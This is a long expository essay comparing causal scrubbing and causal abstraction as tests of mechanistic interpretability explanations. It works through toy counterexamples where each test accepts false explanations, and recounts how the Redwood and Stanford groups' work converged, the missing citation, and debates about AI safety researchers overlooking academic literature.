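Each of the network's five nodes checks whether the input is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs true if most of these checks pass. A false program says that the first two nodes check whether the input is at least 5, the next two check whether it is at most 10, and only the last checks both. This program outputs true if at least four checks pass. Suppose the dataset contains only the inputs 1, 7 and 18.

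| Input | Checks that pass in the network | Checks that pass in the program | Both output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | False |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | True |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | False |

Swapping one node changes at most one vote. The network can go from 0 votes to 1 or from 5 to 4, and the program from 2 to 3 or from 5 to 4. None of these changes affects the answer, so the program agrees with the network after every swap of a single variable.

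Swapping the first two nodes together reveals the mistake. With 1 as the base input and 7 as the source for both, the network has two votes out of five and outputs false, while the program has four passing checks and outputs true. If each of the two nodes has its own source, the network and the program disagree in 5 of the 27 combinations of inputs.

Causal scrubbing changes all five nodes in one run. If we count true as 1 and false as 0, the intact network's average output is 1/3, because only 7 gives true. When the reference input is 1 or 18, the scrubbed network still outputs false, since at most two nodes can vote "yes". When it is 7, the results differ:

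1. The first two nodes may take activations from 7 or 18, because both are at least 5. On 18 the node in fact votes "no", so each of these nodes votes "yes" half the time.
2. The next two may take activations from 1 or 7, and they also vote "yes" half the time.
3. The last node can only use 7 and always votes "yes".

The network then needs at least two more votes from the first four nodes, which happens in 11 of 16 cases. The scrubbed average is 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23 instead of 0.33, so causal scrubbing rejects the program.

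Later Stanford definitions of causal abstraction allow swaps with several sources, so the newer test can reject the explanation too. But five variables can be swapped in 31 combinations, and researchers who only have time to test a sample need to include some that swap more than one variable.

### Parts of an explanation that make no difference

The unused variable C' passed the Stanford test because it never affected the output, and causal scrubbing also accepts made-up variables like this. In the extreme case of a network that outputs "true" for every input, no swap can refute any part of an elaborate circuit proposed to explain that answer.

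Adding invented parts to a hypothesis can even help it pass causal scrubbing. Suppose a researcher adds to the toy hypothesis that C represents "the third number is even" and that D receives this information but ignores it. The algorithm could previously take C's activation from any input. Now it can only use inputs that agree on whether the third number is even, so the false claim reduces the number of possible swaps. A preference for simpler explanations would remove some of these additions, but it's unclear whether it would remove all of them.

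Checking the values in between would catch the rest. A third method, called locally consistent abstractions, does this with an explicit map τ from the activations of each node to the values of its variable. Researchers can learn τ from data, but on the output it has to be the identity, since otherwise an explanation could translate every output to the same value. For each variable, they then check one step of the computation:

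τ(node computed from its parents) = variable computed from τ(parents)

No map can satisfy this for C', so the method rejects it.

The map τ can take a lot of computation to find. Suppose a node holds its input scrambled by a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the program's variable holds the plain input. Running the network and the program takes almost no time, but learning τ would require reversing that function.

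Checking one step at a time can also miss errors that show up in the output. Suppose a network computes the same number twice and outputs the average of the two copies, but the explanation names only one copy. On real inputs the copies are equal, so every step of the explanation looks right. But if both copies hold 0 and a swap sets the named one to 10, the network outputs 5 where the program outputs 10. The Stanford test rejects the explanation, and so does causal scrubbing, because it gives the unnamed copy a random activation.

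The tests also differ in how they score small errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, where tiny differences soon grow large, and the program offered as its explanation does the same calculation with fewer decimal places. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local method gives a small error. After a long simulation, the program's output has nothing in common with the network's, so the other two tests score the explanation as completely wrong.

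Full causal abstraction requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate values as well as its output. It rejects explanations that invent parts and explanations that omit a part that matters. But it is hard to say what "matters" means, because that depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who plans to edit the first copy needs to know about the second, but this is unnecessary for predicting the network's behavior on real inputs.

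### False explanations that pass causal scrubbing

Redwood Research lists several ways causal scrubbing can accept a false or incomplete hypothesis. One involves parts of a network that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. In the GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects, some attention heads lower the score of the name that other heads promote. If the rule always applies in the dataset, these heads only make the network's predictions worse on it.

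Suppose one mechanism adds 5 to the score of the right name, an inhibiting head subtracts 2, and an unnoticed third mechanism adds 2, for a total of 5. If a hypothesis includes only the first mechanism, the algorithm can take the other two activations from a random sentence, where they affect the score of a different name. The right name still scores 5, so the hypothesis seems to explain everything, although it leaves out two mechanisms that matter.

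Redwood's researchers also built a game in which a false explanation makes a network look much better than it is. The input is a number and a setting, easy or hard, and the task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash (a scrambled version that looks random). The network can't compute hashes. On easy inputs, a right guess scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so the network guesses and averages 0.5. On hard inputs, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one −20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. It averages 0.25 overall.

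The false hypothesis is that the network guesses on easy inputs and answers correctly on hard ones. For a hard input, causal scrubbing selects other inputs that have the same answer according to the hypothesis. Half of these are hard inputs, on which the network outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy inputs on which the network happens to guess the bit that is correct for the original input. The scrubbed network therefore earns 10 points on hard inputs half the time, which raises its average on them to 5. Its average on easy inputs falls to 0.25, and the overall average becomes about 2.6.

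In causal scrubbing, information about the right answer enters through the hypothesis, because the hypothesis determines which inputs the algorithm may choose. The causal abstraction test would compare the program's answer with the network's, and the two would never agree on hard inputs.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) describes a simpler kind of failure, in which improvements on some inputs cancel losses on others. In its most practical example, a network is meant to add three random digits and a last number that is either 1 or −1. It computes the sum correctly but then adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter.

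Scrubbing replaces the last number with the last number from a random input. Half the time nothing changes, and the error is 2. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1 and the error is 0, and a quarter of the time −1 becomes 1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. A program that adds up only the first three numbers would never give the same output as this network, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 0%.

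Cancellation is more likely when a network does badly on a task, because the swaps then have more room to improve its answers. On tasks that a network does perfectly, no swap can lower the loss. *Practical Pitfalls* also tested causal scrubbing on a program that adds four digits from left to right without mistakes, using a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had a loss of 0, as did the order that exchanges the first two digits, which leaves every subtotal unchanged. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of wrong subtotals. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2.

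Both methods miss some mistakes. No swap can separate features that always occur together in the dataset, and Redwood Research also warns about features that nearly always do. Suppose a network detects one yes-or-no feature perfectly, and a hypothesis names another that agrees with it on 99% of inputs. If each feature is present half the time, the scrubbed network gives the wrong answer on about 2% of inputs, compared with 50% for shuffled labels, so the hypothesis recovers 96% of the loss. Its IIA is 99%. Whether these scores are good enough depends on how much the 1% of inputs where the features differ matters.

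### An adversary who adds details

Redwood proposes to address this problem by letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. The opponent writes a second hypothesis, and the algorithm makes only the swaps that both hypotheses allow. If the original hypothesis already covers everything that matters, the extra details should not change the score.

In the example with the inhibiting head, the opponent points out that the head matters. The algorithm can then no longer take the head's activation from a random sentence, so the right name scores 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 5. This change shows that the hypothesis is incomplete.

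This also works against cancellation. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a network that receives two bits and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network just outputs the first bit, and a false hypothesis has it output the second. The network is wrong on half of the inputs, and so is the scrubbed network. But the opponent can allow swaps between 00 and 10 and forbid those between 01 and 11:

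| Input | Right answer | Intact network's error | Error under the false hypothesis | Error after the opponent's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The opponent keeps the swaps that hurt the network and removes those that help it, so the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

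In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, a Redwood researcher realised that this is equivalent to choosing the allowed set of swaps that makes a hypothesis look worst. Causal scrubbing instead makes the swaps as random as the hypothesis allows. The researcher regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and would rather have said that it works out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the network does. A hypothesis makes many other predictions, and the one about the most random swaps isn't always the hardest to satisfy.

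An even stricter test would judge a hypothesis only by its worst swap, so that improvements elsewhere could not hide a failure. But the worst case gives little sense of how wrong a hypothesis is, and it would probably be harder to use in an automated search.

An opponent who can only forbid swaps cannot expose some bad hypotheses. If a hypothesis says that every node stores the whole input, the opponent has no swaps left to forbid. If two features always occur together, a hypothesis that names the wrong one allows the same swaps as a hypothesis that names the right one. Redwood's researchers also suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. They thought the problem was probably NP-hard, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general solution.

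### Is causal scrubbing a kind of causal abstraction?

*Causal Abstraction* presents causal scrubbing as one of many methods that fit its theory. But the high-level model in this account isn't the program that the researcher proposed. It has just three variables:

- X is the input.
- Z is 0 if the network runs normally and 1 if causal scrubbing has changed it.
- Y is the output. If Z is 0, Y is whatever the network outputs on X. If Z is 1, Y is the behaviour that should survive the scrubbing.

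If scrubbing leaves the behaviour intact, the three-variable model is an abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the researcher's program out of this model because Redwood's algorithm uses the program only to pick inputs and never intervenes on it. Interventions on the network therefore have no counterpart in the program, so the test can't establish that the network and the program match. The paper scores the three-variable model by drawing inputs and scrubbed runs at random and counting how often the output is the one the model gives.

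The account in *Causal Abstraction* differs from Redwood's method in a few details that can change whether an explanation is judged correct. Its pseudocode handles the parts named in a hypothesis the same way as Redwood's, although it arranges the steps differently. But it draws a separate input for each unimportant part, while Redwood uses the same random input for all the unimportant parts that feed into a node.

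In the earlier network, two parts add the same random error. Redwood's method gives both parts the same input, so their errors still match after scrubbing. The version in *Causal Abstraction* gives them separate inputs, so the errors would partly cancel and make the network look better than it is.

The pseudocode in *Causal Abstraction* also treats unimportant parts differently. Redwood copies an unimportant part's activation from an ordinary run, whereas the pseudocode recomputes it, with a new random input for each connection that leads into it, and so on back to the network's input. An unimportant attention head would then process a mix of pieces from different texts, and its activation might be unlike any that the network normally produces. Redwood uses real activations to avoid this.

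The scores differ too. In the example with the three digits and the last number, the scrubbed network matches the intact one's output half the time, so counting equal outputs gives 50%, while the loss recovered is 100%. Counting equal outputs can also be too strict. When scrubbing swaps the probabilities 0.95 and 0.85, as in the earlier example, neither output equals the original, even though the average loss stays the same.

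The causal abstraction framework could probably accommodate Redwood's score. One could subtract the normal loss from the scrubbed loss on each run, instead of checking whether two outputs are equal, and average the results to get the difference between the two average losses. But the per-run differences could be positive or negative, so large changes in opposite directions would cancel. This makes the score an odd measure of how similar two models are, and it allows false hypotheses to pass the test.

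Causal scrubbing is a case of causal abstraction only in a broad sense. Two different programs lead to the same three-variable model, and the choice of program affects only which scrubbed runs are averaged. *Causal Abstraction* uses almost the same model for ordinary ablation and for circuit analysis, and the model would fit nearly any method that changes a network and checks whether a behaviour survives. This helps describe the methods in the same terms, but it doesn't make a good causal scrubbing score evidence that the proposed program is an abstraction of the network.

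The two methods are more closely connected if one treeifies both the network and the program. Every swap in causal scrubbing is then an interchange intervention on the tree, chosen so that none of the program's values change. If the treeified program is a causal abstraction of the treeified network, these swaps can't change whatever the program implies about the output. On the tree, causal scrubbing's swaps are a subset of those the Stanford condition covers, but this isn't true on the original graph, because the example with P and Q contains combinations that only the tree allows.

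A commenter on the Redwood Research post first described the two methods as the same idea with some differences in implementation. They later decided that causal scrubbing does more than make some of the Stanford swaps, because of treeification, and that it never compares the network with the program's output. They were still unsure how serious or common the disagreements are. The examples in this section don't settle that, since people constructed them to make the methods disagree, and trained networks may rarely behave like this.

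### Whether a stricter test would be better

One could combine the methods by requiring full causal abstraction on the treeified graph. This would reject the program that stores the whole input, the upside-down answer, the invented variables and the false account of the vote. But the number of paths means the test would take a lot of computation for anything but small explanations, and a stricter test isn't always more useful.

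Stricter tests require an explanation to include more of the network, which makes it harder to understand. People hope that explanations that pass these tests will also hold on unfamiliar inputs, but nobody knows how far this is true. Someone who wants to edit activations has a good reason to test what happens after an intervention, but it is less clear that such tests help someone who only wants to predict what an unaltered network will do on new inputs.

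For some purposes, an explanation should fail outside the data it was made for. Anomaly detection researchers want to explain how a model behaves on normal inputs and then raise an alarm when the explanation stops working. If a test rejects every explanation that leaves out the abnormal mechanism, the accepted explanation will also cover the abnormal inputs, and the alarm will never go off.

### Several explanations of the same network

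Even a very strict test can accept more than one explanation. Sometimes this is harmless, because one explanation is a less detailed version of the other. For example, "this part sorts a list" is true of a network that uses quicksort and of one that uses mergesort, a different sorting algorithm. But a hypothesis that spells out the steps of quicksort should fail on the network that uses mergesort.

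*Practical Pitfalls* shows how easily someone can read more into a broad explanation than the test supports. Its example is a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, computes 1 divided by each, and outputs true if the first result is smaller than the second. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that the graph checks whether the first number is larger, because the hypothesis matches the graph's output on every input in the dataset. But the hypothesis doesn't imply that the graph compares the two numbers directly, even though that is the obvious reading.

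Adding detail doesn't help in this case. Suppose the hypothesis also specifies that one node holds the first number and another holds the second. In the graph, these nodes actually hold the numbers' reciprocals. Each number has its own reciprocal, so the same swaps remain harmless, and the more detailed hypothesis passes both tests. Under both methods, the reciprocal counts as another way to encode the number.

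The difference appears only outside the dataset. With −2 and 3 as the inputs, the graph compares −1/2 with 1/3 and outputs true, while the explanation implies false, because −2 is not larger than 3. *Practical Pitfalls* concludes that an explanation can reassure us only as much as the worst mechanism that also fits it would. For someone who wants to know whether a network is safe on inputs that nobody has tried, the other explanations that would have passed may matter more than the fact that this one did.

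## How the groups found each other, and what that shows about safety organisations and academia

Redwood published causal scrubbing in December 2022, more than two years after the first Stanford paper. The two groups found each other in the comments on Redwood's post.

### The exchange under Redwood's post

One comment under Redwood Research's post said the method looked very similar to recent work from the Stanford AI Lab. The reply, apparently from someone on the Redwood team, called causal scrubbing "a pretty different algorithm" but acknowledged that it was obviously meant to solve a related problem.

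Another reader disagreed. They thought that the two methods wrote down explanations in the same format and tested them in the same way, and could find only four differences:

- Stanford's program gives the same kind of output as the network, while Redwood's can give a simplified one.
- Stanford measures an imperfect explanation by the largest group of inputs on which it works perfectly, while Redwood averages over all of them.
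- Stanford's swaps may change the values in the program, while Redwood's leave them alone.
- Stanford makes one intervention at a time, while Redwood makes all of them at once.

The reader thought these were all ways of implementing the same basic idea. They considered the output difference minor, since anyone could add a final step to the network that simplifies its output. They agreed that the Stanford group wanted to use its scores for other purposes, but saw that as a difference in motivation.

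The two commenters disagreed less than it seems. Redwood's algorithm, meaning its procedure for choosing and making swaps, was different. But the list was mostly about what an explanation is and what would count as evidence against it, and the groups had reached nearly the same answers to those questions.

The list soon went out of date. Someone pointed to a paper that Geiger's group had released in January 2023 and argued that three of the four differences had disappeared, leaving only the one about swaps that change the program's values. The list's author agreed that this was now the most important difference, but thought the scores probably still differed too. By then they had also noticed that treeification lets causal scrubbing do things the Stanford test can't, which the list had left out.

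Within a few months, the Stanford definitions moved closer to Redwood's by allowing several interventions at once, and the person who had called the methods the same idea found a difference they had missed at first. Neither development would have been obvious to someone who read the two original papers once.

### A forgotten citation

A different thread contains better evidence about what Redwood knew. In 2023 Stephen Casper, the MIT researcher who had commented on drafts of causal scrubbing, published a series of posts criticising interpretability research in the AI safety community, partly because the community tends to isolate itself from other researchers. A commenter strongly agreed and suggested that causal scrubbing might be another example, since it seemed close to the work of Geiger, Icard and Potts. The commenter quoted a passage from Stanford AI Lab's blog post as evidence, but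 hadn't looked into it very carefully.

A member of the causal scrubbing team replied, "We were quite familiar with Geiger et al's work before writing the post". The team thought the work was importantly different from its own. It had forgotten to include the citation and hoped to fix this in a planned paper.

Redwood's documents made it look as though the team didn't know the Stanford method well, but one author says they did, at least when they were writing the post. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that a team didn't know about related work.

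The reply doesn't make clear when the team first read the Stanford papers. If they read them before designing the algorithm, they created causal scrubbing knowing about the earlier method. If they read them afterwards, they invented it separately, found the earlier work late, and then didn't mention it. The November draft fits the second possibility better, because its authors recommended causal scrubbing on the grounds that there was no alternative. But a team that considered the Stanford test importantly different may not have counted it as an alternative. The reply is also one person's recollection, written in response to a criticism.

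Two pieces of evidence for independence remain. The Redwood team named its influences in some detail (Wang, Conmy and Variengien's circuit, and ARC's heuristic arguments), and the later comparison of the methods, which a causal scrubbing author helped to write, describes them as mostly independent. That description is probably right. The idea may have reached Redwood in some form, but nothing in either group's documents shows that anyone there started from a Stanford paper.

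The post itself still doesn't include the correction. Its related work section leaves out the Stanford papers, and Redwood Research still asks people to cite the forum version.

### The comparison of June 2023

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev published the first thorough comparison, *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, on the Alignment Forum on 8 June 2023. They explained both methods along with locally consistent abstractions, which checks an explanation one step at a time. They gave examples showing that each of the three methods accepts some explanations that another rejects.

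The comparison grew out of the comment thread. The reader who had listed the four differences co-wrote it, then went back to the old comment to link to the new post and note that the list wasn't quite right. Garriga-Alonso had co-written causal scrubbing. The acknowledgements thank Atticus Geiger from the Stanford group, Lawrence Chan from the causal scrubbing group, and Nora Belrose for discussions and feedback. About six months after Redwood's post, people from both groups had helped with one document about both methods.

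Jenner and colleagues thought some of the differences were accidents of history. Redwood's researchers had mostly used their test to check hypotheses, while the Stanford group had also trained networks to fit a program, but either method could in principle serve both purposes. Someone who had worked with causal scrubbing similarly commented that Redwood's rule that swaps mustn't change any value in the program isn't fundamental to the method, and that some of the differences existed only because nobody had got around to writing up the extension. The commenter thought a more important difference was that causal scrubbing specifies which swaps researchers should make, whereas other methods specify only how to make them.

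An outside test of causal scrubbing had appeared even sooner, on 27 March 2023. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three others, is the source of the examples of cancelling errors and of the sum with a wrong last number. Redwood was evidently happy to help people find faults in its method, since it gave the five researchers the code, teaching material and computing resources, and three members of the causal scrubbing team gave them feedback. But the five published on the same forums as Redwood, paid for the work with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and didn't compare the method with Stanford's, which Jenner and colleagues did a few months later.

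### How the Stanford paper changed

The Stanford group's response to causal scrubbing can be followed through one paper, which had a different title when it first came out. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) appeared in January, about a month after Redwood's post. It includes a list of existing methods that the theory covers as special cases:

- LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs
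- causal effect estimation and causal mediation analysis
- iterated nullspace projection, which removes a concept from activations by deleting the directions a probe uses to find it
- circuit-based explanations

It also connects the theory to integrated gradients, a method for working out how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

Causal scrubbing isn't on the list, but that isn't evidence that the Stanford researchers ignored it, since they'd had about a month and the paper must have been largely finished. For the same reason, Redwood's post probably didn't lead them to allow several interventions at once. The commenters who noticed the methods converging were probably seeing two groups fix the same weakness separately.

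The Stanford group submitted the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that month and revised it in December 2024, and the journal published it in May 2025. The final version, *Causal Abstraction*, has a section on causal scrubbing alongside sections on circuit analysis and concept erasure, and it also covers activation patching and path patching. The title of the January version had included the phrase "faithful model interpretation", but the final subtitle was "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability". Whatever the reason for the change, the new subtitle used the same name for the field as the first sentence of Redwood's post.

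The author list had also changed, giving Geiger's affiliation as the Pr(Ai)²R Group instead of Stanford, where Potts, Icard and several others remained.

The paper took 28 months to go from submission to publication, whereas the commenters under Redwood's post worked out most of what the methods have in common within a few months. This comparison makes journals look worse than they are, because the January version was available as a preprint right away, and the commenters could read it and revise their list. Still, anyone who relied on the published literature in 2023 or 2024 would not have learned from this paper how causal scrubbing relates to causal abstraction, unless they saw a revised preprint.

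Even then, the Stanford pseudocode for causal scrubbing picks replacements for the unimportant parts differently from Redwood's, as the previous section described. Geiger had given feedback on a comparison that a causal scrubbing author co-wrote, so the difference is unlikely to come from ignorance of the original. It is unclear whether the changes were deliberate.

### Redwood leaves interpretability

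By the time the Stanford paper described causal scrubbing, the method's inventors had mostly moved on. In his later review of the work, Shlegeris wrote that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the subject a few months later. He wished the team had never tried to produce faithful explanations, and was glad that causal scrubbing had helped convince it to stop.

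The negative results he had in mind were that induction heads aren't the simple circuit many people had claimed, and that the explanation of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects did only moderately well. The second result is somewhat ironic, because the work on indirect objects had inspired causal scrubbing.

Shlegeris's numbers, which he said he couldn't interpret, are arguably weak support for his strong conclusion. But he also doubted that anyone would ever faithfully explain more than a toy network, and an organisation with limited staff can reasonably stop for that reason. That doubt only justifies one organisation's choice of projects, though, and it is a prediction about future research that two or three small case studies can't do much to support.

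The choice also depends on what interpretability is for. Shlegeris pointed readers to a written dialogue with Neel Nanda and Ryan Greenblatt, another causal scrubbing author, in which Greenblatt listed ways interpretability might be useful without explaining 99% of a model's performance and gave his concerns about each. A commenter guessed that most people in the field were already relying on such hopes, even if they sometimes said otherwise when asked. If so, the argument should be about whether Greenblatt's list is complete and his concerns are convincing, and a low causal scrubbing score wouldn't settle either question.

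Shlegeris also thought the work had little influence on other people, and he gave three reasons why few of them had built on it.

Causal scrubbing is moderately annoying to implement. When a reader asked for an open-source version in the comments under Redwood Research's post, there wasn't one yet, and somebody built a limited substitute over a weekend. Redwood eventually published its code with learning materials, but one reply advised people to write their own unless they had a special reason to use Redwood's, which would probably be more trouble than it was worth. The Stanford group, by contrast, released pyvene as a ready-made library.

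Causal scrubbing also makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thought the explanations really were unimpressive, which gave researchers little incentive to get the test working. That is partly right, but the two groups also calculate their scores differently, and Redwood's can be far lower than Stanford's for the same explanation. Stanford's later method searches for the parts of the network that give the highest score, while Redwood's researchers had to improve their hypotheses by hand. Researchers who wanted a good score to publish therefore had a reason to prefer the Stanford test, whether or not their explanation was any good.

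The last reason was that interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether explanations are faithful, and that Redwood hadn't managed to persuade many of them that a poor score meant an explanation was importantly wrong. Researchers outside Redwood have made the same complaint. In a 2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues wrote that most studies evaluate their explanations in ad hoc ways and share no theoretical foundations, which makes progress hard to measure. Redwood had given almost the same diagnosis in 2022 as its reason for inventing causal scrubbing. Two careful general tests had come out in the meantime, but the survey still found little unity in the field.

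Not everybody accepted that the work had sunk without trace. One person replied that there had been "a non-zero amount" of follow-up, and gave examples:

- They had checked explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic and similar problems with their own implementation, and found that the account of modular arithmetic held up quite well.
- Two researchers had used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions to interpretability challenges.
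- Erik Jenner's research was closely related to causal scrubbing and still active.

They agreed that people avoided the method partly because explanations kept turning out to be unfaithful when tested with it. The reply accepted that the method had been used. All the examples involve small networks or people who already knew the authors' work well, so they support Shlegeris's view of the method's influence more than they contradict it. ACDC, which spread the idea in a simplified form, is a better counterexample.

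Stephen Casper, the most prominent critic of the safety community's isolation, had set the challenges in the second example. People from that community used its own method to show that they had solved them.

### Where the people and the methods went

A few years later, the two groups were harder to tell apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) set out an agenda for the field. Its co-authors include Casper, Geiger and Arthur Conmy, as well as Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who both worked on causal scrubbing. Others came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Harvard and MIT. Goldowsky-Dill was by then at Apollo Research and Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, so at least two of the causal scrubbing authors continued in interpretability at different organisations after Redwood gave it up.

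In August 2025, the companies Goodfire and Anthropic arranged a meeting for academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. Christopher Potts from the Stanford group was among those who wrote short papers for it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes an awkward time for the field, when technical progress was fast and successes were becoming more common, but he and his colleagues were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Shlegeris's review is a clear example of this scepticism from someone who had done the research himself. Potts put his draft online before the meeting to start a discussion in the wider community, much as Redwood had done with its own draft in 2022.

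The two 2026 studies described earlier didn't rely on Redwood's full algorithm. In one, He and colleagues made swaps meant to change the answer, as the Stanford researchers do. In the other, Li and Subramani relied mostly on zero ablation, despite Redwood's objections to it. Two studies are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

### The complaint that safety researchers overlook academic work

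Casper also criticised the AI safety interpretability community more broadly, arguing that it had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing areas of research. One example was mechanistic interpretability itself, which he thought requires program synthesis or program induction (methods for producing a program automatically from examples or a specification) or something close to it. He thought the community hadn't understood this and so had done a lot of unproductive work on toy problems, with methods that were unlikely to scale.

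Another example was polysemanticity. Academic researchers had long studied a related problem called disentanglement, which means getting a network to represent different things separately. Casper said the new vocabulary had confused and limited him. He also thought the older literature had produced several useful methods for building networks that are easier to interpret, while the safety community had produced none.

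Several commenters agreed with him. One said that small differences in terminology can isolate a line of research, and that people on these forums coin new terms far too freely. Another made a similar point about causality, the subject the Stanford method comes from. They wrote that, as a rough rule, the Alignment Forum's knowledge of causality stopped at Judea Pearl's textbook and missed most of the valuable work since.

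Their main example was finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's framework for reasoning about causes, developed in the safety community. They thought it was reinventing causal representation learning, an academic field that studies causal reasoning when the variables aren't specified in advance. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they decide which parts of a network a hypothesis can refer to.

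Someone replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and was deliberately extending it. They added that the academic survey the commenter had linked to described the problem of finding the right variables but offered no solution to reinvent. The commenter answered that finite factored sets might well lead to new insights, but that this was unlikely unless the people working on them knew the existing literature, because hundreds of researchers were already trying to answer the same question. Both agreed that people working on AI alignment are insular and often reinvent things.

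Casper also got some pushback on the general point. One commenter pointed out that the safety community was small, had few experienced researchers and might be facing a large and difficult research agenda. Casper was also referred to an argument that reframing ideas can be valuable. He accepted that isolation isn't always bad but said that it usually is, and asked for the best case for it in the examples he'd chosen. In his discussion of two well-known papers, he said that their failure to cite related work was only part of the problem.

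The Redwood case is mild by that standard, because it didn't involve people working for years without knowing of a solution. The team knew the related work and had an opinion on how its own method differed, but left this out of the post. A researcher who read only that post in December 2022 would have thought there was no other general test, and might have spent weeks on an implementation without learning of the other test, which could catch an upside-down answer.

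The commenter who criticised the forum's knowledge of causality also offered an explanation for this kind of omission. They named two exceptions, the Causal Incentives Working Group and David Krueger's lab, and noted that both are part of academia, where people have more incentive to relate their work carefully to earlier research. Conference reviewers can ask about a missing comparison before a paper is published, while forum readers can ask only after a post is published, and its author doesn't have to change anything. At least two readers of the causal scrubbing post asked about the Stanford work, and one of the post's authors agreed that it should have been cited, but the post stayed the same.

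Reviewers aren't a guarantee, though. Redwood's drafts had expert readers too, and the citation was still missing.

### Other explanations for the duplication

The overlap is unsurprising if the idea was already easy to find. Both groups took the practice of overwriting activations from the same earlier experiments. In the thread comparing the two methods, the reader who listed the four differences mentioned working on another approach and increasingly suspecting that it was very similar to both. Jenner and colleagues say that several strands of work had recently developed similar answers, mostly independently, and that much older work contains similar ideas too.

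Three similar tests appeared within about three years, which suggests that the tools needed to invent them were already available. Redwood's neglect of academic papers can't explain the Stanford test, which came first, and probably isn't needed to explain the other two.

The groups also wrote for different audiences. The Stanford researchers published at machine learning and language processing conferences, while Redwood posted on a forum. A commenter on Casper's post quoted the Stanford AI Lab blog, rather than one of the papers, to show what Redwood had missed. A blog post that explains five papers in plain words evidently reaches other communities more easily than the papers do.

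David Reber, a doctoral student in Victor Veitch's lab at the University of Chicago, described the same gap from the academic side. In a comment on the forum, he pointed to a related paper from his lab on controlling image models through the concepts they represent. The lab hadn't made it a priority to write a blog post about the paper, he said, so he understood why people there might not have seen it. On this view academics share the responsibility, because they know where safety researchers read and mostly don't write there. But a safety researcher claiming that a method is new has a stronger duty to search the literature than an academic has to advertise it.

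Differences in vocabulary make it harder for the two communities to search for each other's work. "Resampling ablation" and "interchange intervention" name the same swap but share no words. Both communities use "alignment" in their papers, but with different meanings, so a search for it would bring up the wrong results for either one.

The divide between safety organisations and academia is also probably not the important one here. Mueller and colleagues found little unity across interpretability research, even though most of it is written by people who publish at the same conferences. If academics in a field don't share foundations, they will produce duplicate methods whether or not other researchers publish on forums.

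### What duplication cost and what it added

Whether the duplication was wasteful depends on what Redwood would have done differently if it had started from the Stanford papers. It might have saved time on the basic idea. It would probably have compared the network with the program's own output, and it could have avoided the false explanations that pass only because causal scrubbing never makes that comparison.

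But the Redwood team might also have stopped at interchange interventions. Treeification, the principle of making the swaps as random as possible, and the adversary who adds details to a hypothesis have no counterpart in the Stanford papers of 2020 to 2022. Redwood developed them while trying to score a whole explanation with a single number, which wasn't the Stanford group's aim. People who learn a method first tend to extend it, and it isn't obvious that extending interchange interventions would have led to any of the three. Having two designs also made the June 2023 comparison possible. Its examples show weaknesses in each test that neither group had described as clearly on its own.

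These benefits don't justify leaving out the citation, because a team can design its own method and still cite one it knows. Two sentences about Geiger's papers in the December post would have been enough. The omission delayed comparison of the two methods by about six months on the forum and longer in the journals.

### How much one case can support

People noticed this case because the two methods turned out to be so similar. It attracts less attention when safety researchers read an academic paper, cite it and build on it. Redwood itself cited a good deal of earlier work, including the papers by Meng and by Olsson and their colleagues. To estimate fairly how often safety organisations overlook academic research, someone would have to sample their publications and search for what each one missed. Casper's list of examples isn't such a sample, since he collected them to make his point.

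The case also doesn't show whether academics overlook safety research. The Stanford group could not have cited causal scrubbing before November 2022, and its later paper gives the method its own section. One could test whether academics overlook such work by checking how many academic papers on activation swaps from 2023 onward mention causal scrubbing where it is relevant.

The case is weak evidence that safety researchers don't know the academic literature, because one of the authors says they did. It's better evidence for a narrower claim about habits. A team of eight, with knowledgeable outside readers, published a general method without mentioning the most closely related one, and nothing about the place where they published made them add it later. A few individuals voluntarily did most of the work that later connected the two lines of research, starting with a reader who left a one-line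 comment.
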